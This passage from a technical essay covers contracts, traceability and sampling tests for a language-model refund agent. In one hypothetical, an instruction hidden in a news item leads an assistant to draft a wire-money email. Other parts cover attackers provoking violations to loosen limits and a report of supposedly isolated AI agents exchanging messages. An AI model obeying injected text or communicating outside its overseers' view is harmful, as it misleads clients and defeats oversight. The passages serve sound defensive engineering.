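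Missing evidence is particularly dangerous when it looks like a negative result. Suppose the planner queries the order database for the amount already refunded, and the database times out. If the software records the missing answer as zero, the planner may refund the same mugs twice. Song's contracts give each required piece of evidence one of four statuses: resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. After a lookup error, the agent may only abstain or escalate, and it must name what is missing.

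The contract should also cover side effects, because a component can do damage even when it returns the right output. The reader may not call any tools. The planner may pay only once per request, and each payment call must include the request's number so that a retry does not pay again. *Agent Contracts* (2026) adds explicit limits on resources and time. In the shop, these could stop a planner that keeps querying the database without reaching a decision.

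Finally, the contract should state what happens on a breach. Xiao and colleagues provide three responses to a forbidden tool call: block it, redirect it to a safe alternative, or pass it to a person. The engineers have to choose in advance because the run-time checker cannot choose between them. They should also plan for a failed assumption, since it releases the component from its guarantee while the customer is still waiting for an answer.

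### The refund agent's failure budget

The shop allows 5 wrong refunds per 1,000 emails. Its engineers divide the allowance as follows:

| Part of the budget | Per 1,000 emails | Per month (10,000 emails) |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | 1 | 10 |
| Planner | 2 | 20 |
| Reserve | 2 | 20 |

The planner gets more than the reader because it has to apply the refund policy as well as copy the values correctly. The reserve covers wrong refunds that neither guarantee rules out, such as those caused by an outdated order record or an undetected email outside the reader's domain. If the planner could draw on the reserve whenever it missed its own target, nothing would be left for these cases.

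The three learned components then have these contracts:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | one email in English, from a customer, about one order | a wrong record for at most 1 email in 1,000, and "unclear" for at most 50 in 1,000 |
| Planner | a correct record, current order data and the shop's written refund policy | a wrong payment call for at most 2 records in 1,000 |
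| Fraud scorer | five numbers, each within its stated range | a score that never falls when the amount rises and the other four inputs stay fixed |

A bad contract for the reader would be "extracts the refund details with 99.9% accuracy". It appears to set the same limit but doesn't define what the percentage counts. If it counts fields, each of the three fields could be wrong once in 1,000 emails. If those errors fall on different emails, the reader produces 3 wrong records in 1,000, three times its error budget. The contract also specifies no operating domain, so a supplier could test the reader only on short, tidy emails and report the result honestly.

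A bad contract for the planner would be "given valid input, pays only valid refunds". A supplier could interpret "valid input" as a request that deserves a refund. A planner that paid every request would then satisfy the contract, because the assumption would already contain the decision the planner was supposed to make. A stricter reading makes the contract nearly impossible to meet, because it permits no errors and a language model that handles thousands of records will almost certainly make one.

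The scorer's contract is different because it allows no failures. If s is the score, a is the amount and z is the other four inputs, the contract requires s(a′, z) ≥ s(a, z) whenever a′ ≥ a. A single pair of permitted inputs that violates this inequality is a counterexample. Nobody has to judge whether a request is fraudulent, because the requirement only compares two outputs of the same network.

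"The score rises with the amount" would be a bad version of this contract. A sensible scorer would fail it, because a score already at its maximum cannot rise. The wording also doesn't require the other inputs to stay fixed. If large refunds came mainly from long-standing customers, whose scores are low for good reasons, a reviewer comparing different customers would see scores fall as amounts rose. Even a corrected version works only if the amount can change while the other inputs stay fixed. That would be impossible for a given order if one of those inputs were the refund's share of the order total.

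The corrected contract is still far from complete. A scorer that returns zero for every request never lowers its score, so it satisfies the contract. The shop also needs a requirement on how many confirmed frauds the scorer detects.

### Contracts proposed for language-model agents

The contracts above treat each email separately, but an agent may also work through a long session in which one bad step affects the next. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, proposes a contract for whole sessions, C = (P, I, G, R). The letter G has a different meaning here:

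- P, the *preconditions*, must be true before the agent starts.
- I, the *invariants*, are conditions on the agent's state at every step, such as not revealing personal data.
- G, the *governance policies*, restrict its actions, such as how much it may spend or which tools it may call.
- R, the *recovery mechanism*, specifies what to do after certain violations.

Bhardwaj divides both the invariants and the governance policies into hard and soft constraints. A single violation of a hard constraint breaches the contract. An agent may violate a soft constraint, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers soon enough.

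To allow for the randomness of language models, Bhardwaj defines *(p, δ, k)-satisfaction*. Let C_hard(t) and C_soft(t) be the fractions of hard and soft constraints that the agent meets at step t. Over a session of T steps, and given that the preconditions hold at the start, the agent must meet two requirements:

- P[C_hard(t) = 1 at every step] ≥ p.
- P[whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps] ≥ p.

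Suppose the refund agent has ten soft constraints, with p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 2. It may break one soft constraint at any time, but if it breaks two or more, it must return to breaking at most one within two steps. It must follow this rule throughout at least 99% of sessions. It must also avoid breaking any hard constraint in at least 99% of sessions.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that the soft guarantee is only about recovery and that a limit on the deviation would be a much stronger condition. The number δ therefore does not limit how far the agent may stray. With k = 1, an agent could break all ten soft constraints in every second reply and still satisfy the guarantee, provided that its last reply complied.

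Bhardwaj's main argument for recovery needs similar care because it compares the probabilities of two different events. An agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, completes 100 steps without a violation with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If recovery repairs 95% of violations, the probability that no violation goes unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. The agent with recovery still breaks the rules as often as the one without it. That may be acceptable for a rude sentence followed by an apology, but a refund paid to the wrong person is more difficult to repair, so the shop should make its payment rules hard constraints.

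*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) objects to automatic recovery that relaxes a limit after the agent has violated it, because an attacker could provoke violations until the limit was loose enough. Unlike an unnecessary block, a completed fraud cannot be reversed. The objection is sound, but it does not apply to the recovery that Bhardwaj tested, which left the limits unchanged. The software told the model which soft constraints it had violated and asked for a new answer.

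In Bhardwaj's tests on 200 artificial scenarios, the checking software found every violation listed in the benchmark's labels. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this shows the software implements the contract language correctly, not that it would catch live agents' mistakes. Bhardwaj also reports results from 1,980 sessions with seven language models. Agents with contracts complied with 88–100% of hard constraints, and the software detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that the agents without contracts missed.

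The comparison favours the agents with contracts because their instructions also included the rules, while the other agents had only a description of the domain. Some of the difference may come from telling a model the rules, which needs no formal contract. The judge of compliance was GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the seven models under test.

Xiao and colleagues avoid using a model as a judge by writing rules only about what ordinary code can observe, such as which tools the agent called, with what values and in what order. They tested these contracts on four benchmarks, including τ²-bench, in which agents serve customers under a written policy. Judged by outcome alone, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of the tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it never completed a task in all four attempts without breaking a rule in at least one of them.

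That zero is less alarming than it looks, because between 97% and 99% of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a minor rule against sending text to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. If a contract weights every rule equally, this violation counts as much as a payment to the wrong account, which is a good reason to keep Bhardwaj's distinction between hard and soft constraints.

A simpler design puts preconditions and postconditions around each call to a language model but does not track an agent through a session. Bhardwaj considers it the closest forerunner in this tradition. It may be enough for the shop's reader, which makes one call per email.

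Song is more concerned with what happens to a contract after the first release. The agent's behaviour can change even if nobody changes the application's code, for example when a supplier withdraws a model or a manager changes the refund policy. Song therefore keeps prompts, tool names and test scripts out of the contract. Each rule has a permanent number, which the tests and run-time checks refer to, but the contract never refers to them. If the shop replaces the reader's language model, the engineers rerun the tests for the contract's rules and leave the contract unchanged.

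In Song's method, a run can pass, fail or be indeterminate. Indeterminate runs count as failures for rules on safety and abstention. For rules on quality, Song leaves them out of the pass rate and reports them separately. Song illustrates the method with boundary tests and a constructed example but reports no controlled experiment, so there is no evidence yet that the method reduces errors.

Schuler's dissertation project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology is at an earlier stage, with an evaluation plan but no finished software or results. It concerns *seam contracts*, which apply where a component with explicit rules uses a learned component's output as a fact, a constraint or an action. A seam contract has a schema for that output, a numbered version of the rules in force, a runtime monitor, and a record of each decision. Schuler warns that a new model can keep the same output format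 while making different errors. The tests are therefore still needed after a model change, even if the schema stays the same.

### Whether a learned function can be specified at all

All these proposals face the objection that people use machine learning precisely where they cannot write a specification. A clerk who marks a record as wrong is giving an opinion about the email, not comparing the record with a specification. On this view, the shop can validate the reader by finding out whether it is useful, but cannot verify it without a specification to check it against.

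The objection is right about complete specifications. Even *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, which advocates contracts, accepts that engineers cannot completely specify the behaviour of such systems at the level of the model. But an incomplete contract can still be useful. The fraud scorer's guarantee leaves most of the scorer's behaviour unspecified, yet one counterexample to it shows that the network is faulty.

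Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, argue that engineers often fail to write even the partial rules they could write. In their hypothetical example, an assistant at a financial firm summarises news and drafts emails to clients. An attacker hides an instruction in a news item, the assistant drafts an email telling a client to wire money, and a busy manager sends it. Kumar and Jha propose the rule that material from the news service may inform a summary but may not produce content recommending an action. They consider this rule expressible and enforceable, but its enforceability is more doubtful because software would have to decide whether a sentence recommends an action. A rule that every email mentioning a bank account needs a second person's approval would be cruder but much easier to check.

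Xiao and colleagues tested contracts made of such checkable rules on R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 records of agent behaviour. The contracts identified 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records they flagged were unsafe. The researchers had derived the contracts from the benchmark's list of risks, which probably helped. In the unsafe records that the contracts missed, the danger depended on what a text meant rather than on which action the agent took.

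The shop can use data to specify meaning. The clerks' answers to a set of emails define what the reader should do with those emails only, so the contract also has to refer to the procedure the clerks followed. Two clerks can apply that procedure to any new email, which lets the shop count wrong records. But if the clerks share a mistaken habit, such as ignoring delivery charges, a reader with the same habit will pass.

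Engineers can also base the requirement on what people can perceive. They take emails that the clerks read correctly, add more and more typing errors, and note when the clerks' answers start to change. Up to that point, the reader's answers must not change either. For a camera, they could do the same with blur or fog, without having to define what a pedestrian looks like. This works only for tasks that people do well. If clerks cannot recognise fraud from five numbers, their judgement is not a useful standard for the scorer, and the shop has to rely on confirmed cases.

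Engineers can combine these kinds of requirement, and should do so for the email reader. Its failure rate counts every wrong record equally, so the one error permitted in 1,000 emails could cost the shop €5 or €5,000. A partial rule that sends every request above €200 to a clerk would limit the damage without specifying how to read an email.

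## Tracing a design to weights, prompts, data and tools

After engineers write a component's contract, they need to record which part of the system is meant to fulfil it. For ordinary code, DO-178C requires trace links from each requirement to source code and from all source code back to a requirement.

A trained network breaks traceability from requirements to code at the low-level design, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE of their joint draft standard for machine learning in aviation. Training produces that design, and nobody can trace it directly to functional needs. The requirement above it and the code below it still exist, though the code may be only a short program that multiplies and adds. The draft standard fills the gap with records of the data, the training and the tests.

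### From requirement to deployed network

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, calls its version of this process *learning assurance*. In the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, it covers all the planned actions used to show, with adequate confidence, that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and handle new and disturbed inputs. EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, which the agency has since revised, arranges the work in a sequence that starts and ends with the requirements.

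The shop's fraud scorer illustrates what each step contributes. It is the kind of small network, trained once on labelled examples, that aviation rules are meant for, although those rules don't apply to a shop.

The sequence begins with the requirements that the designers allocate to the learned part. Suppose the scorer must flag at least 90 of every 100 confirmed frauds, and its score must never fall when only the amount rises. A link from the refund agent's requirements to these two shows that someone assigned them to the scorer, but not that flagging 90 is enough. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds this step underdeveloped in EASA's framework, which gives developers only limited guidance on how to derive the learned component's operating domain from the whole system's, derive the networks from the component's domain, and keep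 all of them linked.

Data requirements come next, and they serve much of the purpose that low-level requirements serve for code. If the shop refunds furniture at up to €5,000, the training data must include furniture at those prices. EASA also expects developers to define how complete, accurate and correctly labelled the data must be, and then to check the data against those definitions. These links show that the data included the relevant cases, but not what the network learned from them. The links also depend on the labels being correct, and frauds that the shop never discovered are labelled as honest requests.

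The training record links the data to a specific file of weights. It names the dataset version, the training program, its settings and the computing environment. Bezzecchi and colleagues value this record because it lets engineers look for the root cause of an anomaly and confirm that the delivered model is the one they documented. If the scorer treats every request from Cork as suspicious, an engineer can trace this to a batch of mislabelled Cork orders. But someone has to notice the behaviour first, and the record doesn't show what else the network learned from that batch.

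A model description then specifies the layers, weights, arithmetic and input preparation. It is detailed enough to serve as a low-level requirement, so ordinary tracing can resume here. For example, a reviewer can confirm that the code multiplies the fourth input by 0.73, as the description requires. But the reviewer can't establish why the number should be 0.73, because the description can be traced only to a training run.

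The deployed model may still differ from the trained one. Engineers often train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on smaller ones, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. EASA wants them to document every conversion and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. The shop could run 100,000 requests through both versions and compare the scores. Close agreement would be good evidence that the converted scorer still catches about as many frauds, but weaker evidence that it meets the requirement about amounts. If the original score rises by only 0.0001 between €100 and €101, a rounding error could turn the rise into a fall, so the engineers have to check that requirement again on the converted network.

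Verification tests the deployed model against the requirements from the first step, on data that the developers did not use for training. It is the only link between the requirements and the model's behaviour, and it shows how often the scorer catches fraud in similar data. But it is a poor substitute for tracing code back to a requirement, because a test finds an unwanted behaviour only if one of its inputs triggers it.

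EASA (2026) concedes much of this in a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, accepting that passing requirements down step by step may not fully describe learned behaviour. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. SAE International and EUROCAE restrict the first issue of their standard to level C and below, and to models trained by supervised learning that stop learning before deployment. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will also exclude levels A and B at first. These limits are consistent with EASA's admission. A full set of learning-assurance links is thus acceptable evidence for less critical functions, but neither EASA nor the standards bodies yet treat it as equal to a trace through code for the most critical ones.

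### Where the aviation rules stand

None of this is settled regulation. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They contain general specifications for trustworthy AI and respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply this framework to individual aviation domains. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September 2026 that public comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

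The agency's technical guidance has moved faster. EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and gave the public ten weeks to comment. This issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, and systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

EUROCAE's ED-324 and SAE's ARP6983 are the same standard, which is behind schedule. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited comments on a draft until mid-September, and the two bodies planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication that June. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which appeared in June, still listed the standard as under development. A company that wants to follow the standard should therefore record which draft it used.

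### What implements a requirement in an agent

The shop cannot apply the aviation sequence to its planner because it buys access to the language model from a supplier and has neither the training data nor the training record. The draft standard would not cover the model anyway, since suppliers usually train such models partly by reinforcement learning.

The shop does control most of what surrounds the model. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers, treat an agent as a software system whose behaviour results from programs, configurations and tool interfaces acting together. For tracing, this means that a requirement can have its implementation in any of seven places:

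| Part | What it contributes | How it can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | the behaviour learned in training | the supplier updates the model and keeps its name |
| System prompt | standing instructions to the model | someone edits a sentence for another purpose |
| Tool description | the name, input schema and text that the model sees | the tool's owner rewrites the text |
| Tool code | the action itself | a developer changes the code but not the description |
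| Permissions | what the agent's accounts can read and do | an administrator widens access for a trial |
| Orchestration code | the order of the calls and what each one receives | a developer adds the customer's email to the planner's input |
| Memory | information kept from earlier requests | the agent writes to it while running |

Three of the refund agent's requirements show how different the links can be:

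| Requirement | Implemented by | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1. Never refund more than the customer paid, less earlier refunds | a comparison in the payment tool's code | code review, and tests just below and above the limit | the database of earlier refunds may be out of date |
| R2. Send every request above €200 to a clerk | orchestration code that checks the amount, and a permission that stops the agent's account from paying more | code review, and an attempted payment of €200.01 | the reader may record €250 as €25 |
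| R3. Refuse refunds for damage that the customer caused | one sentence in the planner's system prompt | trials with varied records | the sentence may have no effect, or a different one after a model change |

R1 has the kind of link that DO-178C requires. R2 has two independent implementations, so a bug in the orchestration code does not by itself let a large payment through. R3's only implementation is the sentence "Do not refund items that the customer damaged." No code enforces it, so the payment tool will pay whatever the planner requests within the limits of R1 and R2.

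A prompt is easier to trace than a network's weights but harder to trace than code. Anyone can read the sentence and see which requirement it serves, but they can't tell from it what the model will do. Its effect also depends on the rest of the prompt. A later instruction to "be generous with loyal customers" might weaken it without mentioning damage.

Engineers can test the link by removing the sentence from the prompt. Suppose the planner receives 200 records in which the customer caused the damage, and it refunds 4 of them with the sentence and 120 without it. The sentence is then clearly reducing refunds. If the planner instead refunds 6 without the sentence, the refusals come mostly from the model's own training, and the trace table should name the model version as an implementation of R3. Otherwise the shop would guard the wording of a sentence that hardly matters and accept a new model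 without checking that it still refuses these refunds. The test does not prove that the sentence is enough to meet R3, since the planner still paid 4 refunds with it in place.

Once R3's row is in the table, the shop may decide to run the policy check as a separate call after all, so that the orchestration code can stop the planner from skipping it.

The links also need version numbers, and each request should be tagged with the versions that handled it. Ge and colleagues describe this problem in Claude Research, an Anthropic system in which a lead agent delegates searches to other agents. Users complained that it missed easy-to-find information. The developers could not tell whether the queries, the choice of sources or the tools were the cause until they added records of each run. They also kept old and new versions running side by side during updates so that agents in the middle of a task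 could finish. During such an update, a trace table that lists only the current prompt is wrong for some of the requests in progress.

### Tool descriptions that do not match the code

The planner chooses tools by their descriptions and never sees their code, so a requirement can be traced to a description that matches it and still go unmet because the code does something else. This problem is especially serious for tools that a company gets from others, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools to an AI application and describes each one, but the protocol has no built-in way to verify that the descriptions are true.

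Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, give the mismatch a formal definition. A tool T consists of a description D and code C. Φ_claim is the functionality that the description claims, and Φ_act is what the code actually provides. Ψ_claim and Ψ_act are the claimed and actual effects on the surroundings, such as files written or data sent. The tool is inconsistent when

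(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim).

The two halves are deliberately different. Functionality has to match exactly, while the actual effects need only be among those declared. A description that lists a file write the tool never performs is therefore still consistent as far as effects go, but an undeclared file write makes it inconsistent.

The definition yields seven types of inconsistency, illustrated here with invented tools for the shop:

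| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Finds an order" | also searches the customer's orders at a sister company |
| Overclaimed functionality | "Pays a refund after a clerk approves" | pays without asking anyone |
| Misclaimed functionality | "Finds an order" | cancels the order |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Processes orders" | finds an order |
| Undeclared resource use | "Finds an order" | downloads the entire order history first |
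| Undeclared change of state | "Finds an order" | marks the order as disputed |
| Undeclared data leak | "Finds an order" | sends the customer's address to an outside company |

The ambiguous type fits the formula badly, because a description too vague to claim anything definite provides no Φ_claim to compare with the code. The category is still useful to reviewers, who should send such a description back rather than guess at its meaning.

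Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker, a program that looks for all seven types. It first searches a server's source code for the places where tools are registered and extracts each tool's description and main function. It then follows that function's calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep, and collects their code. It also lists calls that could have side effects, such as sending data over the network.

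DCIChecker uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to compare the description with this bundle of code. Because the wording of the question influences the answer, it uses one prompt to ask whether the description and the code are consistent and a separate prompt to ask whether they are inconsistent. The model answers each with a label and its reasons. If the labels agree, DCIChecker accepts them. If they differ, it uses a third prompt to weigh the two sets of reasons and decide.

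The researchers checked 400 of the program's verdicts by hand, half of them "consistent" and half "inconsistent". *Precision* is the share of reported inconsistencies that are real, and *recall* is the share of real ones that the program reports:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Only asking whether the pair is consistent | 95.88% | 47.21% |
| Only asking whether it is inconsistent | 78.80% | 100% |
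| Both prompts, with a decision when they differ | 96.00% | 97.46% |

The model missed more than half of the mismatches when asked only to confirm consistency. A reviewer who pastes a tool's code into a chatbot and asks "Does this do what it says?" is using roughly the same method.

The recall of 97.46% is probably too high for the full set of servers, because "inconsistent" verdicts made up half of the sample but only about a ninth of all verdicts. The researchers found 5 mismatches among the 200 sampled pairs that DCIChecker had passed as consistent. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 mismatches among the roughly 15,100 pairs it passed in the full study, and its recall would be near 83%. This estimate is based on only five misses, so the true figure could be well above or below it.

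In the full study, Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of them (9.93%) as inconsistent, or 11.20% excluding the 2,170 tools that had no description to check. Inconsistent tools appeared on 35% of the servers, but about 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the cases, so a company that finds three bad descriptions on one server has good reason to distrust the other descriptions there.

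Overclaiming was the most common type, accounting for 35.4% of the cases. According to its description, one tool submitted an order to a trading exchange only after the user explicitly approved it, but its code submitted the order directly. Another was described as converting PDF files "locally" but uploaded them to an outside service. Both mismatches could have arisen without an attacker, since developers may describe a feature they plan to add, or change the code and forget to update the description.

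In the trace table, each tool therefore needs two links from its requirement. One goes to the tool's description, which affects whether the planner calls the tool correctly, and the other goes to its code, which determines what the call does. Someone must compare the description with the code whenever either changes.

### Results that change before the model sees them

Even if a tool's description is accurate and its code is correct, the planner may receive something different from what the tool returned. Most developers build agents with a framework, a library that handles the exchange between model and tools. An MCP result can contain text, a structured object with named fields, an error flag, and other data. The framework determines how much of this reaches the model and in what form.

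Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, followed 18 constructed results through four Python frameworks, from OpenAI, LangChain, Google and Microsoft. At each point where a framework lets outside code inspect the result, Patodiya checked whether the information a given consumer would need was still there. For 13 of the 14 results that tested the main requirements, at least one framework kept the necessary information at a stage where another had lost or altered it. Google's framework met every main requirement.

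The error flag matters most for the refund agent. OpenAI's framework kept the flag for the application's own code but didn't include a usable marker of it in the input it prepared for the model. If the order database fails and the tool returns empty text with an error flag, the planner might see only the empty text and be unable to tell a failed lookup from an empty result.

In one of Patodiya's test cases, the structured object contained the decision "deny" while the text contained "allow". A simple program that read the model-facing message got "allow" with OpenAI's default settings and "deny" with an optional setting. LangChain's equivalent option passed on both answers, which at least made the conflict visible. The test didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show that an agent would have approved anything.

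OpenAI's framework failed 21 checks on results such as images and links, but 18 of those failures disappear if the component that reads the result treats missing and empty optional fields as the same. Whether a change is a fault therefore depends on that component's contract. Patodiya chose the test cases to expose differences, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often results change in practice. The first version of the test program missed one of 12 deliberately planted faults, and correcting it raised the number of differences found from 11 to 13.

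The shop should therefore add the framework, its version and its settings to the trace table as part of the orchestration code. It can test this link without a language model by sending a known tool result through the framework and comparing the output with what the planner's contract assumes.

Ordinary bugs in the servers add to these problems. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examines 279 repositories, selected from 13,555 public ones because they were reasonably popular and contained a real MCP server. Users and developers had reported 3,282 bugs in them, of which 407 concerned MCP itself. The researchers sorted these 407 by hand into five broad categories, and the practitioners they surveyed confirmed that all five occur in practice. Their advice to developers includes testing at the boundaries, validating responses against a contract,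 checking the configuration, and keeping log output separate. The study covers only server code, so a trace has to include both the servers and the frameworks that Patodiya tested to catch the faults found in each.

### Channels that the design does not list

Tracing down from the diagram can check only the arrows that someone drew. To find the others, a reviewer starts from the running system and looks for tools, permissions, stored files and prompt sentences that correspond to nothing in the diagram. The shop might find a tool that changes delivery addresses, left over from an earlier version, or a permission that lets the planner edit customer records when its job only requires reading them.

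Information can also pass between components by a route that appears nowhere in the design. The reviewer can search for such routes in three steps:

1. List every place that each component can write to, including databases, files, logs and memory.
2. List every place that each component can read from, including everything that the orchestration code adds to a model's input.
3. Wherever one component can write and another can read, look for the matching arrow on the diagram.

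A component that writes data and reads it back later counts as two components here. Suppose the planner can add notes to a customer's record, and the orchestration code includes those notes in the planner's input the next time the customer writes. A note such as "customer very reliable, approved without photo" can then influence refunds for years, even though the design treats every email as a separate case. The notes field has no contract, so nobody has checked what goes into it.

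Third-party tools make the search harder because their code may write to places their descriptions omit. Shi and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that also stores each city the user asks about, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. If another tool reads that profile, the two tools are connected in a way that can't be seen from either description. The lists should therefore come from permissions and records of actual reads and writes, with descriptions as a supplement.

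Like any other requirement, isolation needs its own evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had exchanged messages even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. If a diagram has no arrow between two components, the designers intended them to be isolated, but only examining the running system can show whether they are.

When the reviewer finds an unlisted channel, the engineers can close it or make it official. To close the notes field, they need to remove the planner's permission to write to it, because a sentence in the prompt asking the planner not to use it would be another implementation like R3's. If the shop wants the notes, it should add the arrow to the design and write a contract for them, perhaps with a fixed list of permitted remarks and an expiry date for each.

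### Finding trace links with a language model

A large system may have thousands of links, which are tedious to keep up to date by hand. Language models are an obvious candidate for finding the links automatically because they can read requirements, prompts and code. DCIChecker's accuracy is relevant but does not directly show how well this would work. The registration code in an MCP server already connects each description to a function, so the model only has to judge whether a known pair matches, whereas recovering missing links requires picking the true pairs out of all the possible ones.

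The difference is large because few of the possible pairs are real links. For example, 50 requirements and a total of 400 functions, prompt sentences and tool descriptions form 20,000 pairs, of which perhaps 100 are real links. A model that finds 95 of those and wrongly links just 1% of the other 19,900 pairs will recover 294 links, of which 199, or about two thirds, are false. The same error rate would be excellent for checking links.

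Models can also err on simpler sorting tasks. Taraghi and colleagues tested nine models on sorting reports into bugs, feature requests, questions and other. On 40 reports that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, the best models sorted 77% correctly. The models were small or older and the sample was tiny, but the result is a reason for a company to measure a newer model's accuracy on its own documents before relying on it.

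A false link makes a requirement look implemented when nothing implements it, and a reviewer who trusts the table will not look further, whereas a missed link leaves a gap that someone will probably investigate. It is therefore safer to let the model propose links and have a person confirm each one. To check a link to a prompt sentence, the person can remove the sentence and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. The prompts given to the linking model should also ask for evidence against each link, because the model in Shi and colleagues' study overlooked many mismatches when they asked it only to confirm a match.

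## Testing a contract by sampling

A trace table names what should meet each requirement, but only a test can show how often a learned component actually meets it. A sampling test runs the component on a random selection of cases and uses the number of failures to limit how often it can fail on all cases of that kind. For the reader, the engineers would take five steps:

1. Fix the operating domain and a way to sample it. The reader's contract covers English emails from a customer about one order, so they draw at random from last quarter's emails and discard only those outside that domain.
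2. Choose how to recognise a right answer. For the reader, it is the record on which the two clerks agree.
3. Set the sample size and the number of failures allowed before anyone sees a result.
4. Run the reader exactly as the shop will use it, with the same model version, prompt and settings. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to get steadier results, because that changes the behaviour under test.
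5. Report the number of cases, the number of failures and an upper bound on the failure rate.

Engineers often skip the first step because they already have test cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) warns that such cases are often not distributed like real use. A folder of strange emails collected by the support team is good for finding faults, but the reader's error rate on those emails is a poor guide to its error rate in an ordinary month.

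### How many cases the test needs

If the reader fails on a fraction p of emails, and the emails are independent, it gets n emails in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The contract requires 95% confidence, so if the test permits no failures, n must satisfy

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

This gives 2,995 clean cases for the reader's limit of 1 in 1,000 and 1,497 for the planner's limit of 2 in 1,000. The number is roughly 3/p, since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

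After 2,995 clean cases, the shop can report "at most 1 failure in 1,000, with 95% confidence". It can't report a failure rate of zero. A common formula for the standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate, gives zero when a test has no failures, which makes the result look certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such approximations for fewer than a few hundred data points. When failures are this rare, the approximation is unreliable even with a few thousand points.

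An exact method avoids the problem. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses it to test control policies learned by trial and error. If the component fails k times in N runs, the upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% probability. One failure in 2,995 emails gives a bound of about 1.6 in 1,000. The reader has not passed, but the test has not shown that it breaks its contract either. *AgentAssay* (2026) allows for such cases by giving one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. In its example, an agent needs a pass rate of 85%, but after 50 runs the lower end of the confidence interval is 78.9%, so the verdict is inconclusive.

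A test that permits no failures is the shortest, but it also rejects many good readers. Allowing one or two failures requires more emails and gives a good reader a better chance:

| Failures allowed | Emails needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 97% | 39% |

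The engineers have to choose a row before testing. Suppose they plan for 2,995 emails, find one failure, continue to 4,740, find a second and continue to 6,300. A reader that fails on exactly 1 email in 1,000 then has three opportunities to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 9%. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) note in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that a rule chosen after seeing the results needs its own calibration.

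*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) constructs a bound that, with high probability, holds at every point in the test, so engineers can check results as they arrive and stop as soon as the bound falls below the chosen limit. But it only bounds the probability of a kind of failure that has not yet appeared in the test. A reader that keeps making one familiar mistake could meet the limit and still break its contract.

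### Several emails from one customer

The calculation assumes that each email is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the sample contains 3,000 emails from only 300 customers, ten from each. If the reader misunderstands one customer's way of writing, it will probably misread several of that customer's emails. With m emails per customer and a correlation of ρ between results for the same customer, the sample is worth roughly

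n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 1,070

independent emails. A clean result then supports a limit of 2.8 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. The shop would need about 8,400 emails collected in this way, or 2,995 emails from different customers.

Miller's formula for groups of any size adds (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) to the ordinary squared standard error. The sum covers all pairs of different results in the same group, where sᵢ is one result and s̄ is the average. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so about a ninth as many independent questions would have given the same precision.

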